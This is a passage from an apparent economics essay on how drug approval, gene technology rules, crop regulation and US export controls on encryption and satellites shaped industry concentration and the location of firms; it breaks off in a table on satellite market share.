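In Carpenter's model, the agency cares about its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and a recall does not repair it. The agency therefore keeps reviewing until its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict at first, when the agency knows little and would learn a lot by waiting, and it loosens as evidence accumulates.

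A drug's danger has two parts. One is specific to the drug, and the other comes from the company, which may be more or less careful than its rivals. The agency can learn about the company from earlier applications. Let S₀ be the agency's uncertainty at the start of a review, measured as a variance, and σ² the noise in a year's worth of evidence. After t years, its uncertainty is

S(t) = 1 / (1/S₀ + t/σ²)

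Suppose the drug and the company each contribute 1 to the agency's initial uncertainty, and σ² is also 1. The agency's uncertainty then starts at 2 for an unknown company and at 1 for a company it knows thoroughly. After six months of review, its uncertainty about the unknown company's drug falls to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 1. The agency therefore needs half a year to become as sure about the newcomer's drug as it was about the familiar company's drug on the first day. It applies the same rule to both companies, which may be equally safe.

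Carpenter calls the model's other advantage early-entrant protection. The model assumes that patients without a treatment press the agency to approve one, and stop once they get a drug that works. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug helps 40 percent of those not yet helped. The first drug helps 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400, so the agency has less reason to hurry each time, with the largest drop after the first drug. A second drug would have to help two-thirds of the remaining patients to be reviewed as quickly as the first, so the agency may take longer to approve a drug that works better than the first.

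Carpenter expected large companies to benefit most from this protection. It is weaker in fields where new products arrive quickly, because an agency gains less by rushing a treatment's approval when it expects other good treatments soon.

### The test on 766 drugs

In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested these ideas on 766 drugs submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. Most earlier researchers looked only at approved drugs. Including unapproved drugs increased the estimated effect of company size by more than 250 percent, so the earlier studies probably missed much of small companies' disadvantage.

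Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the drugs from companies with annual sales above $13.4 billion, compared with 15 percent of those from small companies. It never approved about a quarter of the small companies' drugs. The expected review time was about two years longer for the smallest company than for the largest, in a period when the average approved drug took just over two years to review.

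Experience with the FDA explained a good part of the large firms' advantage. A company with 30 submissions could expect a decision 15 to 18 months sooner than a company making its first. If a firm's investors want a 20 percent annual return, a 15-month delay costs about a fifth of the product's value. When the researchers accounted for experience, the effect of size shrank by about 30 percent, and by up to 55 percent when they also accounted for mergers. They attributed another 15 to 20 percent of the large firms' advantage to differences in how well patients were organized and how much press coverage their disease received.

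The evidence for early-entrant protection is weaker. The tenth drug for a disease took about two months longer to approve than the first, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for broad categories such as cancer and heart drugs. They thought the categories were too broad for a fair test, since a single one could include both pneumonia and head lice. Their best example is AIDS, where political pressure for new drugs fell considerably after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and the next few drugs took longer to approve even though some were arguably better.

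Political influence does not seem to explain the advantage of large companies. Foreign companies, which could not legally contribute to American campaigns, received approval about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies waited longer than younger ones, and large companies were no more likely than small ones to get a priority rating. Spending on lobbying had no consistent effect once the researchers accounted for the number of past submissions. However, the lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998, so for most of the period the researchers had to assume that the big spenders of those years had also been the big spenders earlier.

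A company on its thirtieth application may get a quick decision because the FDA knows the company or because its staff have learned what the FDA wants to see, and the two are hard to separate. Carpenter and colleagues favor the first explanation because experience mattered more for newly merged companies, whose staff already knew the FDA but whose combined operations were new to it. This evidence seems suggestive at best. The difference matters to newcomers because they can hire experienced staff or follow better guidance, but can't buy a record with the agency except by merging with a company that has one.

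The study also tracked drugs only from the point when companies submitted them for approval, so it leaves out small companies that gave up during human trials. The researchers accept that capture might operate at that earlier stage.

### Small companies return

While large companies were getting faster approvals, many new small ones were entering the industry. In *Consolidation and Competition*, Kettler (2001) described large drug companies merging into a few global firms as many biotechnology companies appeared that specialized in discovery and early laboratory work. According to Backfisch (2018), small firms' share of all drug research projects rose strongly between 1989 and 2010, and their share of new drugs also rose.

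The IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025) has the most recent detailed figures. The institute, part of a health data company, defines an emerging company as one that spends less than $200 million a year on research or has sales of up to $500 million. A company "originated" a drug if it was the first to patent it or the first to test it in people. The applicant is the company that submitted the drug to the FDA.

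| Emerging companies' share of new drugs | Share |
|---|---|
| Originated, worldwide, 2005–09 | 43.5% |
| Originated, worldwide, 2020–24 | 65% |
| Originated, excluding drugs launched only in China, 2020–24 | 58% |
| Applicant for US launches, 2015–19 | 32% |
| Applicant for US launches, 2020–24 | 46% |

The shares vary a good deal from year to year. According to IQVIA's *Emerging and Established Biopharma Renegotiate the Value of Clinical Innovation* (2019), emerging companies both originated and launched 26 percent of new drugs in 2017 and 42 percent in 2018. IQVIA also noted that in the past these companies had sold or licensed most of their drugs before launch.

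Many emerging drug companies now sell to larger ones later than they used to. Over the past decade, 176 emerging companies launched 197 new drugs in the United States. Of those companies, 69 kept their drug and stayed in business, 58 sold themselves to larger companies, and 21 licensed their drug to a larger company. The other 28 had other outcomes, including failure. The acquisitions were worth more than $171 billion in total. AstraZeneca paid $39 billion of that for Alexion, so "emerging" includes some companies that were no longer small when they were sold.

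This division of labor increasingly crosses borders. A start-up in Shanghai can now discover a drug that an American company takes through FDA review. Deals between Chinese and foreign drug companies reached a record in 2025. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide that year, 30 of them only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

### Science, patents and venture capital

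The rise in small companies' share of discovery began with changes in science. Simpson (1998) traces biotechnology to two advances of the early 1970s: inserting a gene from one organism into another, and fusing cells to produce hybrids that multiply. Large traditional drug companies had chemists and big collections of compounds, but these helped them much less with the new methods. University scientists knew those methods best, and some founded companies.

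Government money paid for much of the underlying research. Federal spending on basic research grew by 11.8 percent a year after inflation through the 1960s. Toole estimated that public medical research led to new drugs after an average of seventeen years, with about one extra drug for every $14 million spent. On that timing, the results of the 1960s spending would have started reaching the market in the late 1970s and 1980s. Any company could use published research, so a start-up did not have to pay for a large laboratory to find its first idea.

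Patents made it possible to split the work between companies. A small firm can show a patented discovery to a buyer without much fear that the buyer will copy it. From 1980, American universities could also own patents on work done with federal money and license them to start-ups. Without patents, discoverers would have had a stronger reason to develop and sell their drugs themselves, or to join a large company.

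Venture capital then paid for early trials. Investors have funded thousands of biotechnology companies, many of which failed. Because they spread their money over many start-ups, investors can bear risks that a single start-up could not, which reduces the large companies' old advantage. According to FREOPP, a think tank, emerging companies brought at least 54 percent of the industry's newly approved drugs into human trials in every year from 2016 to 2022.

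None of this required the FDA to ask for less evidence. Approval rules therefore don't explain the revival, although the FDA's trusted approval probably helped unknown companies sell their drugs. The revival also doesn't contradict Thomas, who studied an earlier period of the industry, when the science was different and less money was available to start-ups.

### Did concentration move to the final stages?

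The cost of getting approval could lead a small company to hand over its drug before launch. The last human trials are usually the largest and most expensive, and the FDA requires them before a company can earn anything from selling the drug. Companies don't need FDA permission to discover a drug, so if approval were the main barrier, many small companies would discover drugs but few would apply for approval.

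That describes the earlier biotechnology industry fairly well, when small companies usually sold or licensed their drugs before launch, but it fits the present less well. In 2020–24, emerging companies originated 58 percent of new drugs, excluding those launched only in China, and were the applicant for 46 percent of American launches. The twelve-point gap is rough because the two figures cover different sets of drugs, but it is smaller than we would expect if start-ups usually discovered drugs and large companies developed them. The figures also don't show who paid for the trials, since a large partner may have funded the work behind a small company's application.

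It is harder to attribute the sales of the 58 companies that larger firms bought after launch to the approval process, because those companies had already obtained approval. Their buyers presumably had other things to offer, such as factories, established relations with hospitals and insurers, and a large sales force, which would be valuable even without an FDA. Regulation still played some part in these sales, since much of a drug's later growth comes from approvals for new uses, which require further trials.

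Approval probably shifted concentration from discovery to late trials and sales, most strongly before about 2015. The size of that effect can't be determined from these shares, because nobody has measured how many small companies would launch drugs themselves if trials were cheaper. The best hint comes from medical devices, where Rogers found that innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms after the FDA eased its requirements. Small drug companies may likewise be losing projects because of the cost of approval, even as their share of new drugs grows.

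Small companies also choose projects they can afford to take through the FDA. The IQVIA Institute found that they ran faster and less complex trials than larger companies, and that they launched many drugs for rare diseases and many that were the first of their kind. If early-entrant protection is real, it may now help small companies more often than large ones. When a treatment for a common condition needs a trial of ten thousand people, a large company can still finance it much more easily.

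## Gene technology laws in the United States and Europe since 1976

In the early 1970s some scientists worried that bacteria altered with recombinant DNA, the gene-transfer technique behind the first biotechnology companies, might escape and cause disease. In 1974 leading biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments. Governments later regulated laboratories, drug factories and crops, and some developers moved abroad in response. Moving helped some much more than others. A drug company could make engineered insulin in another country and still sell it at home, but when one company moved its potato research from Germany to North Carolina, the move did not give it permission to plant in Europe.

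### The Cambridge ordinance

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, but applied only to researchers with NIH funding. That year Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings, and the city council imposed a three-month moratorium while a board of residents studied the risks.

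In February 1977 the Cambridge city council unanimously passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, including private companies, and created a committee to review every proposed experiment. Laboratories had to train their staff, put a community representative on their own safety committees, and try to detect whether the bacteria they used were surviving in workers' intestines. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

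Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) recounts scientists' complaints about restrictions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The MIT virologist David Baltimore told his provost that the city prohibited work that the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British government laboratory.

McKibben wrote in *The Gene-Splicers Return* (1980) that companies could leave more easily than universities, and that many people feared the ordinance had scared them off. But that year Biogen, which Gilbert and other scientists had founded in Geneva, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. Its scientific advisers wanted to be close to MIT and Harvard. Its finance chief knew that Cambridge was stricter than other places, but he thought the fight there was settled, whereas nobody could predict what the neighboring towns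 would do. Biogen even alerted Cambridge that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978.

Biogen then helped the city write a version that covered commercial production. The company accepted inspections, health checks and fees, but objected to renewing its permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then shut down. The council agreed to annual inspections instead and passed the new ordinance in April 1981.

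The Genetics Institute, another start-up with Harvard founders, first tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents attended a meeting on the plan, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* quoted a local alderman who would have preferred to ban all DNA research. The company withdrew and went to Boston, which also had no rules but began drafting some after residents protested. It opened a laboratory there but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

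Scheffler argues that settled rules mattered because these companies needed bank loans for their laboratories, and lenders asked the city's committee for proof that a firm had its approval. The companies had to borrow because venture capitalists wanted to pay for scientists rather than construction. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to use for anything else. The state's biotechnology association later promoted ordinances modeled on Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules.

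By 2000, Cambridge had more than 40 firms working with recombinant DNA (Lipson and Chalfen 2000, *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*). *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe 2008) concludes that the restrictive ordinance anchored the industry in the city. The universities are the obvious alternative explanation, since Biogen would probably not have considered a city with strict rules without them. However, Somerville and Boston were nearly as close to Harvard, and the Genetics Institute had tried both before it settled in Cambridge.

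That comparison shows that two companies preferred strict, settled rules to no rules and a public fight, but it doesn't show that companies prefer strict rules to lenient ones. In California, Genentech set up in industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville because it expected Berkeley to pass rules. In 1982, the *New York Times* attributed California's faster early growth to looser regulation. Two-thirds of the Massachusetts firms surveyed in 1990 worried that local rules would be an obstacle.

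The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) also includes a provision from 1993 for keeping local rules up to date. Changes to the NIH guidelines take effect locally if the health commissioner has not acted on them within sixty days, so laboratories are not left under outdated standards if the commissioner neglects to act.

### Hoechst's insulin plant

West Germany had no law on gene technology factories in the 1980s, so when the chemical and drug company Hoechst wanted to make insulin from engineered bacteria in Frankfurt, it had to apply under ordinary building and emissions rules. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) reports that after the Green Party joined the government of the state of Hesse in 1985, the new environment ministry blocked some of Hoechst's permits and revoked others. A later government restored the permits. Opponents then handed out ready-made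 objection forms, and the company had to deal with the objections before the authorities could approve the plant.

Williams reports in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany* that Hoechst got permission for the second stage of the $40 million test plant, but that more objections delayed it. A paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag, reported that the permit offices lacked expertise in biological safety and relied on a federal committee whose powers in permit cases were undefined.

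In November 1989 an administrative court in Kassel ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, the court held that companies could not build or operate such plants until parliament specifically allowed gene technology. Companies may normally do what no law forbids, but under this ruling Hoechst needed a law that did not yet exist, and it could do nothing itself to meet that condition.

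Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act the next year. The act required companies to notify the authorities or obtain their consent for all work with modified organisms, and to follow current scientific safety standards. The rules were burdensome, but they gave Hoechst a legal way to seek approval. Parliament eased the act in 1993, after researchers argued that it restricted academic freedom.

The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reported that the authorities approved Hoechst's plant, by then a $66.8 million project, in June 1994, more than two years after the company applied. Production began only in the late 1990s. The insulin itself went through review faster. Hoechst applied to sell it in November 1995 and had permission for the whole European Union by February 1997, according to the European Medicines Agency.

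The delays kept Hoechst from making engineered insulin in Frankfurt but did little to keep Germans from using it, because foreign companies were already selling it in Germany. Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, reports that 176 of the roughly 57,000 medicines approved in Germany in early 1993 came from gene technology, and that 60 of the 176 were insulin. The list counted each dose and form separately. Foreign companies supplied most of these products or licensed them to German firms. Weber and colleagues found that the imports attracted little protest, even while activists were fighting the Frankfurt factory.

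### Whether German drug firms fled to America

Several large German companies built up biotechnology abroad in these years, and the German press treated this as an exodus. Their choices varied a good deal:

| Company | Biotechnology abroad | Biotechnology in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | New investments in France and Belgium; research in the US | Insulin plant in limited use until at least the mid-1990s |
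| Bayer | Production in Berkeley, California, from 1988 | Delayed plant in Wuppertal |
| BASF | Research center near Boston, opened in 1993 | Most of its biotechnology research |
| Schering | Two Californian companies, bought in 1990 | Research in Berlin |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Research in Vienna | Production in Biberach |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Little | Research and production |

Weber and colleagues attribute much of this to the anti-biotechnology movement and the uncertainty it created. Approval of a facility took a few months for Boehringer Mannheim in conservative Bavaria, a year or two for BASF in Ludwigshafen, and four years or more for Hoechst in Frankfurt. One drug executive told them that a one-year delay in launch cut a product's total return by 30 percent, while exceeding the development budget by 50 percent cut it by 10 percent. The loss from delay was larger than discounting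 alone would produce because several companies were racing to sell the same few proteins and patent terms kept running during the wait.

The clearest case is Hoechst, whose board decided in 1988 to put future biotechnology investments outside Germany because of approval delays and bad publicity.

Dolata disagrees that the companies were fleeing, and concludes that they were following international strategies that had little to do with conditions in Germany. BASF had entered biotechnology late and wanted access to Boston's universities and to the American market, and it kept most of its research in Ludwigshafen. Schering bought American companies for similar reasons and did not shrink its laboratories in Berlin.

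This is convincing for BASF and Schering, since neither closed anything at home, but it fits Hoechst poorly, given the board's decision. The two Boehringer companies also count against blaming national law, because they kept their production in Germany under the same law. But Weber and colleagues think it mattered that both were in places with stable, pro-business governments and that neither had a big chemicals division competing for the same money. A diversified company could drop a delayed insulin project and invest in plastics or ceramics, but a pure drug company had fewer alternatives.

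Most of these decisions came before the 1990 act, so they are better evidence of the effect of having no settled rules than of the effect of the act itself. Not all of the work returned to Germany after the act was passed and later eased. Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect the company's biotechnology research to return. Weber and colleagues point out that much of the know-how in biotechnology is unwritten, and that research and production benefit from each other, so work tends to stay where it started. The move also caused problems for Bayer, because it split the work among several American business units that had little experience developing products together.

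Production was easier to bring back to Germany. Aventis, Hoechst's successor, won approval for another insulin plant in Frankfurt in December 2000 and broke ground four months later, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The €150 million plant supplied Germany, Britain and the United States. Insulin had been made in Frankfurt since 1923 and the city still had the skilled workforce, which may be why production could resume there so easily.

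The episode is weak evidence about small firms, because Germany had almost none in this field. Large numbers of start-ups appeared only in the late 1990s, after the government began to support them and venture capital became available. A start-up with a single product and no foreign subsidiary would presumably have found a four-year permit dispute much harder to survive than Hoechst did.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

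Rules on crops were broader, because they governed what farmers could grow as well as what companies could test. A 1990 European directive required companies to get permission before releasing any modified organism into the environment. To sell a crop, a company also needed support from other member states, which several governments began to withhold in the late 1990s. The EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

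Applications for field trials in the EU fell from more than 200 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than 100 by 2002. Governments could still permit trials during the halt, but companies seem to have stopped testing crops because they no longer expected to sell them. Activists were also destroying some trial fields, so the halt may not explain the whole fall.

In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. According to eFeedLink (2012), staff in Limburgerhof would fall from 157 to 11, and BASF would cut 63 more jobs by closing sites in Germany and Sweden. These reductions add up to 209 positions, but the company put its total loss in Europe at 140, so about 70 jobs presumably moved to other European sites. Research continued in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium, as well as Raleigh, so the common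 description of the move as a transfer of BASF's plant research to America is only partly right.

BASF also ended development of every product intended only for European fields. These included three starch potatoes and one that resisted blight, Spudman reported in *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012). Hoechst had moved investment to make and sell much the same kind of product, but BASF could not save its European potatoes by moving, because it had designed them for European growers. A rule that stops work at a site is likely to reduce local jobs and skills, while the closing of a market may lead developers to drop the product altogether or turn to products for other countries.

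It is harder to say whether regulation or public opinion closed the market. Stefan Marcinowski, a BASF board member, blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians, according to DW's *Giving in?* (2012). The head of the plant science business also mentioned regulatory conditions, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). The EU had approved one of the starch potatoes, Amflora, for growing in 2010, after more than ten years of review. If the approval rules had been the only obstacle, BASF would have had good reason to keep selling it. Public hostility was probably the deeper cause, and it worked partly through the approval system, since the governments that blocked crops were answering to voters who disliked those crops.

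The EU is loosening its rules for newer techniques, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Until now it has treated most gene-edited plants like other genetically modified crops. A new regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply for another two years, according to *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026). It divides the plants into two categories, with Category 1 covering those whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding. Once national authorities confirm that a plant qualifies for Category 1, the law will treat it much like a conventional plant. Other edited plants will still need tracing and labeling as genetically modified, according to AgroSpectrum's *Innovative new genomic techniques (NGTs) to enhance agricultural sustainability and competitiveness*.

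The rules apply equally to imports, so a European breeder gains nothing under them by moving its laboratory abroad.

### The cost of approving a modified crop

Most published cost figures come from the largest seed companies. In a 2011 survey of six of them, bringing a new trait, such as insect resistance, to market cost $136 million and took 13.1 years, according to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011). Regulation accounted for $34 million of that cost, about a quarter, according to the blog UC Weed Science. In a similar survey in 2022, the total cost had fallen by $21 million but the time had risen to 16.5 years, according to AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*.

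The longer wait probably hurt developers more than the lower cost helped them. Another 3.4 years of waiting cuts the present value of a product's sales by 28 percent at a 10 percent cost of capital and by 46 percent at 20 percent, so small firms with expensive capital lose more.

Independent estimates for a single market are closer to the 2011 survey's $34 million than they first appear. The economist Peter Phillips reports that about 50 studies put the average cost of compliance at $7.8 million per trait in one market, with a range from $53,000 to $14.8 million. The 2011 survey covered traits approved for growing in two countries and for import into at least five, and $34 million spread over seven approvals is about $5 million each. A developer of corn or soybeans can't easily skip the import approvals, because grain from many farms is mixed in trade.

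These costs favor crops with large markets. In 2019, canola, corn, cotton and soybeans covered more than 98 percent of the land planted with modified crops. Before 2000, a few public institutions released modified crops, including a papaya from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and a flax from a Canadian university. Such developers have since largely disappeared. Companies would favor major crops even without regulation, but a cost of $34 million is much easier to justify for corn than for flax.

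### Why seed companies merged

Between 1985 and 2000, larger firms bought about 75 percent of the small and medium-sized companies doing agricultural biotechnology research, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2020). Monsanto then bought almost 40 biotechnology and seed companies. Later mergers reduced six dominant firms to three.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rising Concentration in Agricultural Input Industries Influences New Farm Technologies* found that seed companies merged to acquire technology and to spread the large fixed costs of approval over bigger markets. The best statistical evidence comes from pesticides. Using data from 1972 to 1989, Bryant and colleagues found that the costs of research and of pesticide regulation both reduced the number of companies, and that smaller firms suffered more, according to Seed World's *Diving into the Mega-Merger Waters* (2019).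 This evidence is indirect for crops, although the same firms often sell both pesticides and seeds.

Patents explain the mergers at least as well as approval costs do. Brennan, Pray and Courtmanche, in *Impact of Industry Concentration on Innovation in the U.S. Plant Biotech Industry*, attribute the mergers to the nature of biotechnology research and to strong American patents, and do not treat approval costs as a main cause. A gene for insect resistance earns nothing until someone puts it into a variety that farmers want to plant. The company with the gene therefore needs good seed lines and a sales network, which usually belong to other companies. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* describes many mergers that combined these assets.

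Seed companies were merging before genetically modified crops existed. Multinationals bought many of them in the 1970s and 1980s, and a good number of these buyers had sold them again by the early 1990s, according to the Cato Institute's *Worrisome Crop*. The multinationals that stayed and expanded were mostly the ones with large investments in biotechnology. Either patents or approval costs could explain this timing, because biotechnology brought both to the seed business at once.

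Approval costs explain little of the last round of mergers, because Monsanto hardly needed Bayer's money to get a crop approved. Monsanto sold $10.2 billion of seeds and traits in 2015, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Mergers and Competition in Seed and Agricultural Chemical Markets*. The full cost of one trait, spread over thirteen years, is about $10 million a year, or a thousandth of those sales. Approval costs probably explain more of the earlier sales by small companies, for which $34 million could exceed everything they had raised. No study has measured how many of those companies would have stayed independent if approval had been cheaper.

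Europe's new law may provide some evidence on whether approval costs kept small breeders out of the market. A developer needs about two and a half times as much annual revenue to break even under the rules for modified crops as under lighter rules, according to one estimate covering three gene-edited products. If approval costs were the barrier, more small breeders should start selling category 1 plants after 2028. If few do, patents will be a more likely reason. The regulation requires the European Commission to study how patents affect breeders' access to genetic material.

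## Export licensing of encryption and satellites

An export license is permission to send a product, or the knowledge needed to make it, to another country, and may be required even if the product is legal at home. In the 1990s an American software company could sell encryption of any strength in Ohio but needed a license to sell strong encryption in Germany. From 1999, American satellite makers needed arms-export licenses even for sales to close allies. Some encryption companies responded by starting new development work abroad. Satellite makers mostly stayed in the United States and lost orders to Europe, though researchers dispute how many of those losses the rules caused.

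### What counts as an export

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department's munitions list covers military goods, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's list covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and its rules are generally less strict. The 2026 US directive against Anthropic's AI models is also based on export law.

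Drug companies got around the ban on exporting unapproved drugs by producing them abroad. This workaround is harder under these export control lists because they cover technical data as well as products, so sending designs to a foreign factory can itself require a license.

A conversation inside the United States can count as an export. *Deemed exports*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applies the term to any release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country. Denning and Baugh's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (1999) gives a similar definition for encryption. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the munitions rules treat such a release as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen, while Commerce counts only the most recent one. If an engineer gave up Chinese citizenship and became Canadian,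 showing that engineer a controlled design would be an export to both China and Canada under the munitions rules, but only to Canada under Commerce's.

These rules affect hiring and research as well as trade. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reports that one large space company said it had stopped hiring foreign nationals, although qualified Americans were scarce. Another said each foreign hire required a license, a written control plan, special training, changes to the building and the computer network, and someone to escort and monitor the employee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) found that 28 percent of universities that dealt with export controls had changed their research spending because of them, compared with 9 percent of companies. Few of those universities exported any products,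 so the bureau thought the likely reason was their foreign students and professors.

### Encryption limits in the 1990s

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and each extra bit doubles that number. Until 1996, products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the munitions list, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list. It allowed exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits if the company submitted a plan to add key recovery, which would let the authorities decrypt messages.

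*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprints a 1998 report by a committee that advised the Commerce Department on these rules. The committee thought 56-bit keys were already too weak to protect valuable secrets, since a $250,000 machine had just broken one. It also complained that foreign rivals were telling customers that all American products had a back door for the US government.

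The committee's best example of lost business was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, and Brokat supplied it. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so the sales American companies lost went well beyond encryption.

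Unpredictable licensing seems to have mattered more than slow licensing. In 1995 the State Department approved routine encryption exports in less than a week on average. By 1998 the Commerce Department often took 90 days, because the FBI and the National Security Agency also reviewed applications. Germany was no faster, taking two to three months for a new product and about six weeks for a routine shipment. But German companies knew they would get the license, so they could promise delivery before it was issued. Foreign customers often gave bidders 30 days and asked for an assurance that the license would come, which American companies could not safely give.

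### Counting foreign encryption products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting foreign encryption products in 1993, and its president presented the results to Congress. By December 1997 it had found 656 products from 29 countries. Hoffman and colleagues updated the count in May 1999 and found 805 from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

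The count is good evidence that foreign customers had alternatives, but weak evidence that the export rules had created them. It covers products rather than sales, and the advisory committee warned against using such counts to measure the damage. The 1999 update took three weeks and relied mostly on web searches, so some of the 149 additional products may have existed earlier. The researchers did not recount American products, which numbered 963 in 1997 and had probably also increased as the internet grew. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition opposed to the controls, paid for part of the work.

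Hoffman and colleagues were cautious about the cause, noting that foreign teams had submitted 10 of the 15 candidates for the US government's next encryption standard. Much of the expertise was already abroad, and the export rules left foreign developers a market that American companies could not fully serve.

### American companies that developed encryption abroad

In May 1997 Sun Microsystems planned to sell encryption software made by Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet rocket scientists, according to CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997). Sun owned 10 percent of Elvis+ and denied trying to get around the rules, Tech Monitor reported. By March 1998 a government inquiry had delayed the plan for nine months, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in EKR's *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (1998).

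RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, had more success because it got the government's agreement first. WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy* says the firm helped RSA set up an Australian subsidiary. The subsidiary hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a free program for secure web connections. American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* described the resulting product as RSA's first available abroad with keys of any length. Tech Monitor reported that RSA's head, Jim Bidzos, said moving production offshore was the only way to compete with rivals such as the Irish and British company Baltimore Technologies.

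The Commerce Department approved RSA's plan on the condition that no American technology or staff went into the product, as Bellovin (1999) noted in *RSA's Australian deal*. RSA therefore could not transfer its engineers to Brisbane and had to find people abroad who already knew how to do the work. So encryption development moved offshore mainly through new projects, while existing American laboratories stayed. Other American companies made agreements with foreign suppliers, who added the encryption to American software. The advisory committee thought these agreements were legally risky but expected more of them, and believed the existing ones had built up skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

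Sun and RSA were established companies. A start-up would presumably have found it harder to afford a foreign subsidiary, as in the drug industry. But the export rules also gave small foreign companies such as Brokat a chance to grow, so the rules may have favored large firms within the United States while making the world market less concentrated.

The government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for review before selling them abroad and report their exports afterward, and some sales to foreign governments and militaries required a license, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Diffie and Landau (2000) wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw the new rules as a victory. A year later, eWeek's *Crypto Headache* (2001) reported that some companies were still struggling with the approval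 process.

It is unclear whether the relaxation brought much encryption work to the United States. Companies had less reason to start new teams abroad, but RSA's Australian developers were already in Australia when RSA hired them, so they had no American jobs to return to, and Brokat already had its customers. The foreign-product counts above end in 1999, so they can't show whether development abroad slowed afterward.

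### Satellites return to the munitions list

Commercial communications satellites moved from the munitions list to the Commerce list in 1996. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed at launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped review the failure, and a congressional committee concluded that they had illegally given China information useful for missiles. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the satellite's export license had never covered. Congress nevertheless returned satellites to the munitions list. The change took effect on March 15, 1999, according to the Department of Commerce.

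The stricter rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China. A company needed an agreement from the State Department before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. The department denied only about 1 percent of license applications from space companies, so most of the harm came from delays.

From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space marketed "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no controlled American parts. Customers could launch them on Chinese rockets, while American rules prevented such launches for satellites with those parts. An Indonesian operator ordered one for this reason, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). American parts suppliers could therefore lose business even when a European company would have won the satellite contract anyway. The Canadian supplier Com Dev also cut back on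 American parts because of license delays.

The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* lists other orders that went to Europe. In 2003 the operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for one satellite. Chinese operators stopped buying American satellites entirely. The munitions list can't be responsible for all of these losses, because separate sanctions banned satellite exports to China from September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

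### How much of the market American companies lost

The size of the fall in America's market share depends heavily on what is counted. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives three measures:

| American share of | Before the 1999 change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
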